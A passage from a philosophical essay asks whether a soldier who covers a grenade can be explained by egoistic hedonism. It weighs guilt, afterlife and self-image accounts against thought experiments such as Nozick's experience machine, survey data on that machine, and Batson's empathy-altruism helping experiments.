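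The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the guilt explanation. First, it may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it is true of all. Second, guilt may presuppose a desire to do what is right, which is not a desire about oneself. The second objection resembles Butler's, and a hedonist can answer it the same way, by accepting that the soldier has this desire but denying that it is ultimate. The hedonist might also trace the guilt to training instead of desire.

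But a soldier who saves others only to escape guilt must have an odd attitude to his concern for them. The psychologist Karl Duncker (1941), in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, compares a toothache with the pain of being left out at a party. Someone with a toothache cares about the damaged tooth only because it hurts, and he wants the pain to stop. The pain of being left out comes from wanting to join in. Duncker grants that this pain can become so strong that the person left out wants only to be rid of it, even if he has to leave and give up the desire. But he thinks that only in extreme circumstances is a person divided in this way, with one part of him wanting to join in and another wanting only relief.

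The soldier's guilt would be more like the pain at the party. If he wants to save his comrades only to relieve his guilt, then he would be better off without his concern for them. He can't get rid of that concern in three seconds, but if he shelters, he has years to try. A reader who proposes the guilt explanation in a comment on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* adds that a rational person could probably overcome survivor's guilt. A man who cared only about his experiences would have a strong reason to try, with 292,000 hours at stake. So the guilt explanation requires G to be below −73,000 even after he has done everything he can to feel better.

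### Reward after death

A soldier who believes in an afterlife may expect a great deal after covering the grenade. But he would also die if he sheltered, only fifty years later. If he expects to reach the same heaven either way, then covering the grenade gains him nothing and costs him 292,000 units. He has to believe that covering it improves his prospects. Let V be the value of heaven to him, and let d be the amount by which covering the grenade raises his probability of getting there. Leaving guilt aside, he does better to cover it if

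d × V > 292,000

This condition is easy to meet. If heaven is worth a million years of ordinary waking hours, V is 5.84 billion, and d need only be greater than 1 in 20,000. If heaven is infinitely good, however, both acts have infinite expected utility as long as he has some chance of heaven either way, so the theory can't rank one above the other.

An afterlife may also let the soldier find out whether the five lived. His experiences would then depend on the outcome, so the 0.9 probability could matter to him directly even with an experience-only function.

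This explanation applies to few people, since it covers only those who believe in an afterlife, think that this act will improve theirs, and act for that reason. Duncker has an opponent of hedonism describe an atheist who shoots a dictator to save his nation, certain that he will die and expecting no reward. This is only an illustration, because Duncker does not name a real assassin. But if even one soldier without religious beliefs has covered a grenade, defenders of the reduction need another explanation for him.

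The explanation may not fit many believers either. A person can believe in heaven and act for some other reason. If he thinks heaven rewards only people who act for the sake of others, he can't expect to earn the reward by acting for it alone.

### The value of death

All these sums assume that death has a utility of 0. In decision theory, adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change any choice, so the zero point is arbitrary and only how death compares with the other outcomes matters. If utility is a running total of pleasure minus pain, 0 is the natural value for death, since having no experiences adds nothing to the total. But an experience-only function does not have to be a running total. The soldier might think a life that ends at 25 is better or worse than its total of pleasure minus pain implies.

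Suppose that dying now has the value D. Covering the grenade then beats sheltering on the guilt account if

G < (D − 58,400) / 0.8

If D is −50,000, because he dreads a life cut short, his average hour of guilt must be below −0.46. If D is 50,000, an average of about −0.04 is enough. The guilt account therefore depends heavily on the value we give death. The account based on his last three seconds fails for almost any value of D. At 1,000 times the ordinary intensity, those seconds add less than one unit, so D would have to be above 291,999, which means that death, without counting any heroic joy, would have to be nearly as good as fifty years of ordinary life.

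A defender could also stop adding up hours and use an experience-only function that ranks a short life with a glorious ending above a long, ordinary one. This makes the soldier's choice easy to model, but the defender still has to explain why those three seconds deserve so much weight. The obvious answer is that the soldier believes he is saving five lives, which suggests that he cares about the lives themselves.

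### Pleasure in the thought of acting

On another account, the soldier needs no reward because he does whatever is most pleasant to think about when he decides. The thought of his comrades walking away alive attracts him, the thought of leaving them repels him, and together these feelings outweigh his fear. He isn't comparing total pleasure, so no pleasure has to make up for the 292,000 hours he gives up.

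The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) cites the philosopher Moritz Schlick for a view of this kind, that pleasure generally motivates us to pursue ends that are pleasant to imagine, rather than pleasure itself. Schlick was looking for causes, since he held in *Problems of Ethics* (1939) that the central question of ethics is why people act morally, and that this is a question for psychology, which studies the laws of human behaviour.

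But the cause of a desire is often different from its *object*, the thing desired. Low blood sugar may make someone want a steak even if he has never heard of blood sugar. Similarly, a pleasant thought may cause the soldier to want his comrades to live, but the object of his desire is still that they live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Gosling similarly held that people often come to want a thing for its own sake because the prospect of it pleases them. So even if this account were entirely correct about the soldier's psychology, his desire would still be for an event.

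If the soldier wanted only the pleasure of thinking that his friends were safe, he would not need to cover the grenade. He could take shelter and imagine that they were safe. He might object that the thought would stop being pleasant once he saw that it was false, but he could avoid seeing this by keeping his eyes shut.

Duncker informally tested this on a friend during a walk. He asked whether the idea of eating a plateful of strawberries was pleasant, and the friend replied that it gave him actual pleasure. Duncker then asked whether he would rather enjoy the idea or eat real strawberries, and whether his answer would change if someone had removed the best ones. The friend preferred the real strawberries as long as they were pleasant at all. Duncker concluded that no amount of pleasure in the idea could equal even a small pleasure in eating, so the two were not stronger and weaker forms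 of one feeling. His other example is an explorer dying of thirst in a desert, who is tormented by the thought of water just when water seems most delicious.

One friend's answers can't establish that these are different kinds of feeling. He may have chosen the poor strawberries because imagining good ones gave him very little pleasure. His choice does suggest that he wanted to eat strawberries, and that enjoying the thought of them was no substitute. That doesn't mean he desired an outside event, and Duncker thinks that people want food and drink for the pleasant experience. But he argues that a desire for a child's happiness, or for the victory of a good cause, comes from a personal attachment, and that people can't cultivate this attachment for the sake of the enjoyment without damaging it.

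A comment on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* proposes a version of the account based on self-image. The soldier enjoys thinking of himself as someone who would die for others, and when the moment comes, losing that image seems worse than dying. He might act to avoid the pain of losing it. That pain would have to be about 350 million times as strong as ordinary experience if he felt it in the last three seconds, and it would work the same way as guilt if he felt it in the years after sheltering. If the thought of losing the image simply moves him to act, then the thought causes his action, and we still have to find out what he wants.

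Psychologists between the wars distinguished different ways in which pleasure might govern behaviour. Duncker mentions William McDougall's "hedonism of the present", in which pleasant feeling sustains an effort already under way. He also mentions the "hedonism of the past" in Leonard Troland's *The fundamentals of human motivation* (1928), and compares it with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which pleasure strengthens whatever response led to it. The reduction is a hedonism of the future, on which people act to obtain experiences they have not yet had. Evidence that past pleasures shaped the soldier's character, or that present feeling drives him on, does not support it.

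In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) argues that people will keep doing something only if it satisfies what they see as their self-interest, though he adds that this need not be their motive. His thesis might explain why the soldier has spent years helping his friends, since he probably found it satisfying. But a person who dies covering a grenade does it only once, and no later satisfaction can encourage him to do it again.

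We can't tell from a desire's causes that it is for an event, either, since past pleasant rewards could also have taught the soldier to pursue pleasure. LaFollette proposes to tell the motives apart by what people would do in other circumstances. Someone who helps others in order to feel satisfied would happily stop if she could get that satisfaction another way, whereas someone who wants them to be well would not.

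We can treat a more recent proposal in much the same way. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) reports the philosopher Declan Smithies's argument that desires reduce to pleasure and displeasure. This argument concerns what a desire consists of, although it sounds like the reduction. Pallies takes no position on that question, but he explains how a pleasure can have an object. If some strange chain of causes made solar flares give him pleasure, he would not necessarily take pleasure *in* solar flares. For that, he would need a pleasant experience that represented a solar flare as happening. Pallies says that Smithies uses a similar case to make a similar point.

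Suppose, then, that the soldier's desire just is a tendency to feel pleasure at the thought of his comrades living and displeasure at the thought of them dying. These feelings are part of his experience, but they are about his comrades. One of Pallies's examples is a violinist who loves the idea of having an audience's full attention, but is so absorbed in playing that she never learns whether anyone is listening. She delights in the idea of people listening, and whether they are doesn't depend on what she experiences. If Smithies is right, we could measure how strongly the soldier wants each outcome by how pleasant or unpleasant he finds the thought of it. He can feel differently about two outcomes that he would experience in the same way, so the resulting utility function could be event-based.

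### When a hidden reward is no longer testable

If one of these explanations fails, a defender of egoism can try another. In *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, Brunero describes an argument that Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson make in their book *Unto Others*. They argue that social psychology has been unable to prove that people are ever altruistic, because someone can always invent an internal reward to explain apparently altruistic behaviour. An internal reward is a psychological benefit of helping others, such as a warm feeling or the avoidance of guilt or painful memories. In the grenade case, an egoist can appeal to all three rewards. The soldier gets the warm feeling before he dies, and his death spares him both the guilt and the memory of the explosion.

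We can reasonably explain different soldiers' choices by different rewards, since people's motives vary. We can test each explanation as long as we can learn about the reward without relying on the choice it is supposed to explain. For example, we could ask soldiers about their religious beliefs before battle, measure how guilty survivors feel and for how long, or ask what a soldier would do if a pill could remove the guilt.

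The explanation can't be tested when the soldier's act is the only evidence for the reward. Suppose an egoist infers from the soldier's choice that he must have expected an average of less than −0.25 an hour. If we then learn that the soldier expected to recover within five years, the egoist replies that he must have expected those years to be worse than −11.5 an hour. If we learn that he expected no guilt at all, the egoist concludes that his joy in the last three seconds must have been immense. Nothing a soldier did could count against this theory, because the egoist works out the numbers from whatever the soldier chose.

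An egoist may insist that there must be some such reward, because the soldier did what he most wanted to do. This argument reduces to the tautology Feinberg rejected, and it would be just as true of a soldier who pushed a comrade onto the grenade to save himself.

The claim that the soldier wanted the five to live also needs independent evidence. If our only evidence is that he covered the grenade, we can always explain his choice by assuming that he valued their lives highly enough. We need to know what else he did for them, especially when he had nothing to gain and no reason to feel guilty if he did nothing.

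## Tests that hold experience fixed and change the event

We could learn more about what the soldier wants if we could keep his experiences the same and vary only what happens to the five. Let e(w) be everything an agent experiences in world-state w, over his whole life, and let u(w) be the utility he gives to w. If the reduction is true of the agent, his utility function must be experience-only:

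u(w) = u(w′) whenever e(w) = e(w′)

One strict preference between two such world-states refutes the reduction for the agent who has it. He can't prefer one event as a means to a better experience, because e(w) and e(w′) already include every experience that the events lead to. Indifference in one case proves much less, because the reduction is true of an agent only if he is indifferent in every such case. A man may not care whether a stranger wins a game of chess, and still care whether his daughter is safe.

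Suppose the soldier covers the grenade in both w and w′, but the five live in w and die in w′. He dies with the same thoughts in both, so the reduction requires him not to care which happens. It is hard to believe that a man who has just thrown himself on a grenade doesn't care, but we can't confirm from what he did that he does.

However, the soldier chooses between acts he has beliefs about, not between w and w′ themselves. Suppose he could cover the grenade in two ways, both fatal to him, one giving the five a 0.9 chance of living and the other 0.5. He would surely pick the first, which looks like a preference for w over w′. But he knows the chances as he acts, so he would also die more hopeful if he picked the first. Because his beliefs are part of his experience, a soldier who cared only about dying hopefully would make the same choice.

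The remedy is to let him choose in advance what he will later believe. If he can choose a false belief, the more comforting belief no longer has to go with the better event.

### A pill that removes the guilt

Suppose that before the soldier decides, someone offers him a pill. If he takes it and shelters, he will believe for the rest of his life that the five survived. He might still be ashamed of having sheltered, so the pill will also make him remember the grenade as a dud, and nobody will ever correct him. He is certain that the pill works, but he also knows that it doesn't change the five's chance of survival, which is 0.2 if he shelters and 0.9 if he covers the grenade.

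With the pill, he has an ordinary life ahead of him whether the five live or die. On the scale used for the guilt account, that life is worth 292,000 units, so:

EU(shelter with the pill) = 0.2 × 292,000 + 0.8 × 292,000 = 292,000

Covering the grenade is still worth about 0, and he no longer has to die to escape the guilt. The guilt account therefore predicts that he takes the pill and shelters, however terrible the guilt would have been. The face-value reading predicts that he still covers the grenade, because he wants his comrades to live and the pill changes only what he will believe about them.

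This second prediction assumes that he wants the five to survive enough to die for that alone. A soldier might care about the five and also dread the guilt, and need both motives to give up fifty years of life. He would cover the grenade without the pill but take shelter if he had the pill. So sheltering wouldn't show that he cares only about his experiences, though covering the grenade despite having the pill would show that the guilt account is wrong about him. We could learn more about a soldier who shelters by asking whether he would make a smaller sacrifice, such as giving up a month's pay to raise the five's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.3, knowing that he will believe they survived in any case. A man who wanted only to avoid guilt would refuse to pay anything.

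The pill doesn't remove a hope of heaven, so the example requires a soldier who expects no afterlife. It doesn't remove the pleasure of dying heroically either, but that pleasure would have to be hundreds of millions of times as intense as ordinary experience to outweigh the life he could have if he survived.

### The sick friend, the forgotten killing and the false discovery

A reader's comment on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* describes a case where the better event gives you the worse experience. Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he recovers but gives off a chemical that convinces you for life that he died, and you never meet again. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you believe for life that he recovered and went to live on another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

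Anyone who prefers contentment to grief and cares only about experience has to choose Pill B, but the commenter presumes that you will choose Pill A. The case resembles Rawls's story of the devil and the man leaving for war. It is a tougher test than one that holds experience exactly fixed, because when two outcomes feel the same, a person might pick the better event merely to break a tie. Someone who chooses Pill A accepts years of needless mourning so that his friend can live.

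Another reader objected that if you can't tell the hallucinated friend from the real one, the hallucination may be conscious too. We can avoid this problem by leaving out the conversations, because believing that a friend is well and far away is still much more pleasant than believing that he is dead.

Another comment asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug would then make you forget it and you could never find out. The commenter expects a person with a perception-determined function to say yes and most others to say no. But a squeamish person with such a function might also refuse, because the drug removes the memory of the killing but not the experience of doing it, and a few minutes of horror could easily outweigh the pleasure $100 would buy. The test therefore needs a payment large enough to make up for the horror, and the commenter does allow a larger one.

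The replies to the comment raise other difficulties. One reader would not trust anyone who claimed he could remove the consequences of a murder but offered so little. Another thought hardly anyone would seriously say yes, since people care more about not seeming dangerous than about seeming honest. Someone else replied that few acquaintances would accept $100 but many would accept $100,000. But even someone who would kill for $100,000 need not have an experience-only function. If he would refuse a smaller sum that more than made up for the unpleasantness, the victim's life matters to him.

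In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than research that the real thing could not compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take one. He adds that he would not enter a holodeck, the simulated environment of *Star Trek*, even if he could take a pill to forget that he had entered.

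Yudkowsky doesn't think that events matter apart from everyone's experience. He asks himself whether he would value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and decides that he would not. A scientific discovery has its full value for him only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it. We can model this by letting J be the joy and letting D be 1 for a genuine discovery and 0 for a fake one, with

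u = D × J

If J stays at 10 and the discovery turns out to be fake, u falls from 10 to 0. This function therefore fails the requirement above, even though it gives no value to a discovery that nobody enjoys.

Yudkowsky requires only that somebody have the experience, so a function of this form could explain the soldier's choice, because the five would have lives to enjoy. It could not explain his choice if the joy had to be the agent's own, since the soldier will never enjoy his comrades' survival.

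### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers have argued most about a case of lifelong deception. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences at a time, coming out briefly between periods to choose the next, and while inside you would believe that it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you would not have to stay out to look after them. In his 1989 version, you enter for life and forget that you chose to. Nozick thought that we would refuse, and that our refusal would show us that something matters to us besides our experiences.

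The machine tests every utility function that depends only on experiences, including those on which you value experiences for something other than their pleasantness. Such a function has the form u(w) = f(e(w)), where f can be any function. The machine can give you any sequence of experiences, including the exact one you would have had outside, so its best programme is worth at least as much to you as staying out, and more if you can think of any improvement. If you accept the description of the machine and still prefer to stay out, your utility function can't have this form, unless the experience of choosing makes the difference.

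Nozick suggests that we want to do things and not just seem to do them, that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The soldier's reason differs from all three. Nozick also imagines a *result machine*, which would produce in the world any result you would have produced, and he is disturbed by the thought of machines living our lives for us. The soldier would presumably be delighted if a machine saved the five. A person could happily spend his life in the experience machine and still want his friends outside it to be safe, so accepting the machine would not commit him to indifference about whether a grenade kills them.

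One of Nozick's later examples is closer to the soldier's concern because it involves wanting something for someone else. We would not wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected, in which critics only pretended to admire their work and an apparently faithful partner had secret affairs. We want more for them than a life that feels good.

### What people say about the machine

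Several researchers have asked people whether they would plug in to Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the story and found a smaller majority for reality, 71%. When they offered a pill instead of a machine, the proportion choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But their pill makes people feel better without changing how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it can still see his real friends and isn't giving up reality for pleasure.

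According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe de Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. He told one group nothing about their real life, another that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only half of the third group wanted to leave. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he concludes that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual, and that refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that they value reality. He defends a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which also cites risk aversion and people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

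Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. He must now choose one permanently and will forget the choice. Respondents say what would be best for Boris himself. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept most of this story but made the two lives equally long and happy.

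In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later returned to scenarios in which the respondents themselves are offered the machine. He told one group that the machine would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people. He told another group the same, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not the respondent accepted the offer.

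| Survey and scenario | Respondents | More enjoyable life | Life so far | Chose reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers, Nozick's original | 79 | Machine | Reality | 84% |
| de Brigard, real life not described | 24 | Not stated | Machine | 54% |
| de Brigard, real life in prison | 24 | Machine | Machine | 13% |
| de Brigard, real life as a millionaire | 24 | Probably reality | Machine | 50% |
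| Weijers, Boris | 77 | Machine | Half and half | 45% |
| Rowland, Boris with equal happiness | 81 | Equal | Half and half | 90% |
| Weijers, personal offer | 140 | Machine | Reality | 58% |
| Weijers, family and friends already inside | 101 | Machine | Reality | 32% |

### Does attachment to the present explain the answers?

De Brigard and Weijers both appeal to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Since the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did when they could do so freely. People seem to give losses about twice the weight of equal gains.

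This could lead someone who cared only about experience to refuse the machine. Suppose an hour of his present life is worth 1 and an hour in the machine is worth 1.5. If he counts losses double, he compares 2 with 1.5 and stays where he is. His refusal would then be a mistake about how to get what he wants, not evidence of a desire for reality.

The bias is probably real, but it doesn't explain all the answers. Weijers reports that the share of people choosing the machine was 40 percentage points higher in Boris's case than in Nozick's original one. He attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past between the two lives. After all these changes, 45% still chose reality for Boris, although he would have enjoyed the machine far more.

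In de Brigard's scenarios, status quo bias favours staying in the machine, so it can't explain why anyone chose to leave. Students who knew nothing about their real lives may have hoped for something better, but that can't be true of the three out of 24 who chose a real prison. Three answers are weak evidence, and some students may have answered carelessly. Still, the reduction is a claim about everyone, so its defenders have to explain away every such answer. De Brigard's task is easier, since he only has to show that the usual reaction to Nozick's story has another explanation.

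Those who chose the machine don't confirm the reduction either. Rowland points out that a person can value both pleasure and reality and give pleasure more weight. That would explain why de Brigard's students were much keener to avoid the prison than to avoid Monaco. Yudkowsky, crediting a paper by Sober and Wilson, similarly argues that for all value to reduce to happiness, happiness must be the only consequence that counts in every decision, not just the most important one.

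Rowland's survey comes closest to holding experience fixed. Of the 81 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 73 chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious flaw that the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73, when asked to explain the choice, said it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

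The encyclopedia also describes a *freebie problem*. Anyone less than certain that only experience is good for us should choose reality when doing so has no downside, just in case. This weakens Rowland's argument about well-being more than it helps the reduction. A person who chooses reality because it might be good for him wants his own good, whatever that turns out to be, and he already wants something other than an experience. Still, the respondents were judging what was best for Boris, and a person can believe a life is better for someone without wanting it more.

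A better version of the test would ask people about their own lives and add a small drawback to reality, such as one bad headache a year. People who were indifferent would then choose the machine, as would anyone who cared only about experience. Those who still chose reality would strictly prefer it. The drawback should be large enough to notice but too small to outweigh a real concern for events.

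### Answers that break the rules

Many respondents refuse the machine for reasons the researchers told them to set aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's survey resisted some part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. We learn little from such answers about what people ultimately want, since someone who cares only about experience should also worry about a faulty machine.

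Other answers that broke the rules are more revealing because they concern other people. Some of Weijers's respondents said they had responsibilities to others. In a study by Guido Löhr (2018), a philosopher wrote that they could not ignore their husband and son, and another respondent objected that his girlfriend would be sad. Researchers studying what makes a life good for the person living it have reason to discard these answers, because the question was about the respondent's own well-being. But the reduction covers all desires. Inside the machine, the respondent with the girlfriend would have had a simulated girlfriend who was perfectly happy. If he stayed out because the real one would be sad, he wanted to prevent something he would never experience.

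Weijers's 2018 surveys support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The proportion of people who would enter a machine rose from 42% to 68% when their family and friends had already done so, even though each person would be alone in a tank. Weijers takes the increase to show how much people value their existing relationships, but it might also show that they expected to be lonely outside, which someone who cared only about experience would want to avoid. The 58% who refused the first offer are harder to explain under the reduction, because the machine would have given them better company than they had.

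### Distress at the moment of choice

A defender of the reduction can reply that none of these tests holds fixed the experience of choosing. Someone who reaches for Pill B knows for a few moments that he is letting his friend die, and someone about to enter the tank knows he is about to be deceived. Perhaps people refuse because they find that thought unpleasant *now*, even though they would be happier later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a broader version of this reply to Matthew Silverstein (2000), who argues that pleasure shapes all our desires and that even the wish to stay in reality comes from a concern with pleasure. The reply is especially plausible for surveys, where people can enjoy thinking of themselves as honest or brave without giving anything up.

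Nozick anticipated the point about distress, asking what a few moments of it would matter compared with a lifetime of bliss, and why we should feel distress at all if plugging in is the best decision. For distress to explain the choice of the soldier offered the guilt-removing pill, three seconds of discomfort would have to outweigh 292,000 ordinary hours.

The encyclopedia's reply to Nozick is that people often refuse brief suffering that would bring a long-term gain. They put off going to the dentist, or never see another continent because they are afraid of flying. Some refusals of the machine may well be like this. But a person who avoids the dentist only out of fear would usually welcome a sedative. We can likewise offer the soldier a second pill that makes him calm about taking the first. If his distress were the only obstacle, he should take both pills and then shelter. If he refuses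 them because the five would probably die, he isn't just trying to avoid distress.

The defender could answer that the soldier also finds the thought of the sedative unpleasant. But the only evidence for this discomfort would be the choice it is supposed to explain, as with the egoist's hidden rewards.

Nozick's other question, why we should feel any distress at all, is harder to answer. If the soldier wanted his comrades to live only for the sake of his own later experiences, he would have no reason to want their survival once the pill could give him those experiences without it, just as a person has no reason to want a hammer once the picture is on the wall. If the thought of their deaths still horrifies him, his desire for their survival doesn't depend on what it will do for him, even if, as Silverstein argues, pleasure shaped that desire.

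We can only guess what a soldier would do with such a pill, because no soldier has ever had one. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that surveys about the experience machine can't succeed, because respondents can't adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The encyclopedia answers that people who aren't facing it may judge more rationally, and that the surveys are meant to improve our reasoning about well-being, not to predict behaviour. This is a fair defence of the surveys as evidence about well-being, but the reduction is a claim about what motivates people when they act. To test it on behaviour, we need choices with real consequences, such as those in psychology experiments where people can either help someone in distress or walk away.

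## Evidence from helping experiments and from people who risked death

When Daniel Batson began his experiments, psychologists had long assumed that people help others only because helping ultimately benefits themselves (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). Batson set out to test this assumption. He started with an emotion he calls *empathy*, which includes feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from *personal distress*, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

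People who feel more empathy help more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes an experiment by Dovidio and colleagues (1990) in which a young woman had two different problems and each participant focused on one of them. Participants who felt empathy for her were more willing to help, but only with the problem that had aroused their empathy.

This doesn't show why they helped. According to Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, empathy gives a person an ultimate desire for the other person to be better off. An egoist can reply that empathy is unpleasant and people help to stop feeling it, or that people who feel empathy expect more guilt if they refuse and more pride if they agree. Batson therefore looked for situations where these explanations predict different behaviour.

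### The shock experiment

In an experiment by Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), each student watched what seemed to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was actually an actress on a recording. She appeared to be suffering, and after her second trial she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

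The experimenters told some students that if they refused, they could leave at once, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very similar to the student's own, which tends to increase empathy, or very different.

| Share who agreed to take Elaine's shocks | Free to leave | Must watch eight more trials |
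| --- | --- | --- |
| Low empathy (Elaine seems different) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine seems similar) | 91% | 82% |

The result counts against the *aversive-arousal* explanation, that people help in order to stop the discomfort of watching someone suffer. If that were their only motive, students should help less when they can easily leave. Students who felt little empathy did help less, but nearly all of those who felt a lot of empathy took the shocks, even though they could have ended their discomfort by leaving.

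Each group had only 11 students, so the percentages stand for 2, 7, 10 and 9 people. Among students who were free to leave, 10 of 11 helped in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in 500 experiments. The more important comparison is among students with high empathy, of whom 10 of 11 helped when escape was easy and 9 of 11 when it was not. Groups of 11 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of easy escape on these students. The result is more convincing because it recurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts six experiments by Batson's group on this explanation, and In-Mind's *Altruism*, a review by some of the experimenters, counts more than half a dozen that use the same logic.

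One of the six came out differently. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with Batson's hypothesis, because someone can want to help Elaine for her own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain. But if empathy for a stranger usually isn't enough to make people accept painful shocks, it probably wouldn't be enough to make the soldier give up his life. He would need a much stronger attachment, such as the one he has to his comrades.

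The argument also has a gap, because people who leave the room may keep thinking about Elaine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people with high empathy expect the memory to keep troubling them, so leaving is not an easy escape for them. *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* (Stocks, Lishner and Decker, 2009) tested this by telling some participants that a memory procedure would soon delete what they had heard about a person in need, and others that it would strengthen the memory. Participants with high empathy tended to help even when they expected to forget.

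This is the closest anyone has come to offering people the guilt-removing pill. It is a weaker test than the imaginary pill, because the participants gave up very little by helping, and some of them may have doubted that a psychologist could delete a memory.

### Reputation, guilt and mood

People might also help because they fear what others will think. Fultz and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and then invited them to spend time with her. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the experimenters told some to imagine Janet's feelings and others to concentrate objectively on her writing technique.

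In one version, only the student would read the notes. The student answered in a sealed envelope and knew that Janet would not hear of a refusal. In the other version, the experimenter read everything and Janet would learn of a refusal. If empathy makes people help only because they expect more blame for refusing someone they feel for, it should have had little effect when refusing was secret. But in both versions, students with high empathy offered Janet more time than those with low empathy.

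A person who refuses to help in secret can still feel guilty, and guilt matters more in the soldier's case. In *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988), Batson and colleagues gave some participants an excuse for refusing, such as the information that most people before them had refused. Participants with low empathy tended to use the excuse, while those with high empathy mostly still helped. An egoist can say that the excuse didn't remove the high-empathy participants' guilt, since a person who feels deeply for someone may feel guilty about refusing whatever other people did. That doubt is reasonable, and we could check it by asking participants how guilty they expected to feel.

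The same paper includes a test for pride. Some participants expected to help a person and then learned that they would not. If they had wanted to be the one who helped, they should have been disappointed even when the person's trouble ended some other way. Participants with high empathy were just as pleased when it ended without their help. They apparently cared that the person was all right, not who had helped.

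Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Their own experiments favoured this idea, which implies that people will help less if they expect something else to cheer them up. Batson and colleagues (1989) told some participants that they were about to watch a video of a kind known to "cause strong feelings of happiness and pleasure", and asked them to name a film or programme that would have that effect on them. May (2011) reports in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that checks confirmed that these participants expected to feel better. Those with high empathy still tended to help.

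Another possible reward is the pleasure of seeing the other person recover. To test this, Batson and colleagues told some participants that they would hear how the woman they helped was getting on, and others that they would hear nothing (*Empathic Joy and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*, 1991). People with high empathy did not need the promise of news in order to help. Like the soldier, those who expected no news were acting for a result they would never learn about. But they could still enjoy believing that they had helped her, just as the soldier can die hopeful.

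A later meta-analysis, *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe and colleagues, 2020), found that instructions to remain objective reduce empathy, but that instructions to imagine another person's feelings don't significantly increase it. So experiments like the one with Janet may compare people who feel normal concern with people who are holding it back. This finding doesn't undermine the comparison, and it suggests that people ordinarily feel concern when they hear about someone in trouble.

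A different objection applies to the experiment with Elaine, where the students with high empathy were the ones who resembled her. Cialdini and others argued in 1997 that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is a way of helping oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if people were unsure where they ended and the other person began, their behaviour should show it. A student who offers to take Elaine's shocks knows that she will feel them herself. A defender of the reduction would also gain little from the objection, because even a student who thinks of Elaine as part of herself will not feel Elaine's relief.

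### Can the experiments refute egoism?

Sober and Wilson accept that these experiments refute the simpler forms of egoism, but they still regard the question as open because an egoist can always propose another internal reward. They don't think it matters that the rewards are internal. Nobody would call a heroin addict an altruist if he helped people because that was the only way he could get the drug, and Sober and Wilson see no difference between him and someone who is "hooked" on the good feeling that helping brings.

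Their best example concerns an experiment in which Cialdini's group offered people music to improve their mood. Sad people are usually sad *about* something, and not just any pleasant experience will remove that sadness. A person who is sad about someone in need may therefore expect that the music won't improve her mood, and help that person in order to feel better.

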